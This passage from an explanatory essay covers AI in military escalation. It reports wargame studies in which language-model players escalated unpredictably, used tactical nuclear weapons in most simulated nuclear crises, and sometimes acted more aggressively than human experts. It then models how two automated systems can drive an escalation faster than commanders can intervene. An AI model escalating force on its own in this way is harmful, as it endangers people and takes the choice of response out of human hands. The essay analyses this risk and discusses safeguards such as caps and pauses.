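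In later games, language models made the decisions. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models play the leaders of eight invented countries, and all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 simulated nuclear crises with newer models, published in 2026, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of them. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) ran a fictional US–China crisis with 214 national-security experts and with players simulated by language models. The experts' and models' choices broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and small changes in the scenario affected them strongly.

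These results concern general-purpose models that decide on national strategy, so the nuclear figures don't apply to a small model that picks radio channels. Unmanned forces might also make some incidents less dangerous, at least while people still choose the response. In wargames by Erik Lin-Greenberg, players responded less forcefully to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft.

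The conjecture is about what happens when nobody has time to choose a response. Suppose side A's system answers each action with one 1.3 times as strong, and side B's answers with one 0.7 times as strong. Each full exchange multiplies the strength by 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91, so the confrontation dies down. Then B installs an update that raises its multiplier to 0.9. Each exchange now multiplies the strength by 1.17, and after 20 exchanges the actions are about 23 times as strong as at the start. Commanders have 20 hours to intervene before that point if each exchange takes an hour, but just over three minutes if each takes ten seconds.

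B's engineers could have tested their update thoroughly and found that every response was still weaker than the action it answered. But whether the exchange escalates depends on B's ratio of response to action multiplied by A's, and the engineers can't test that because they don't have A's system. A real confrontation is far less regular than this example. Commanders can also cap the strength of any automatic response, which would stop the growth at a known point.

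Writers on the subject often compare the problem with the stock-market "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Automated trading worsened the fall, and a five-second halt in one key market, which the exchange could impose on all traders at once, helped to end it. No equivalent authority can pause two opposing armies, so each would have to build pauses into its own systems and accept the risk that the other side does not.
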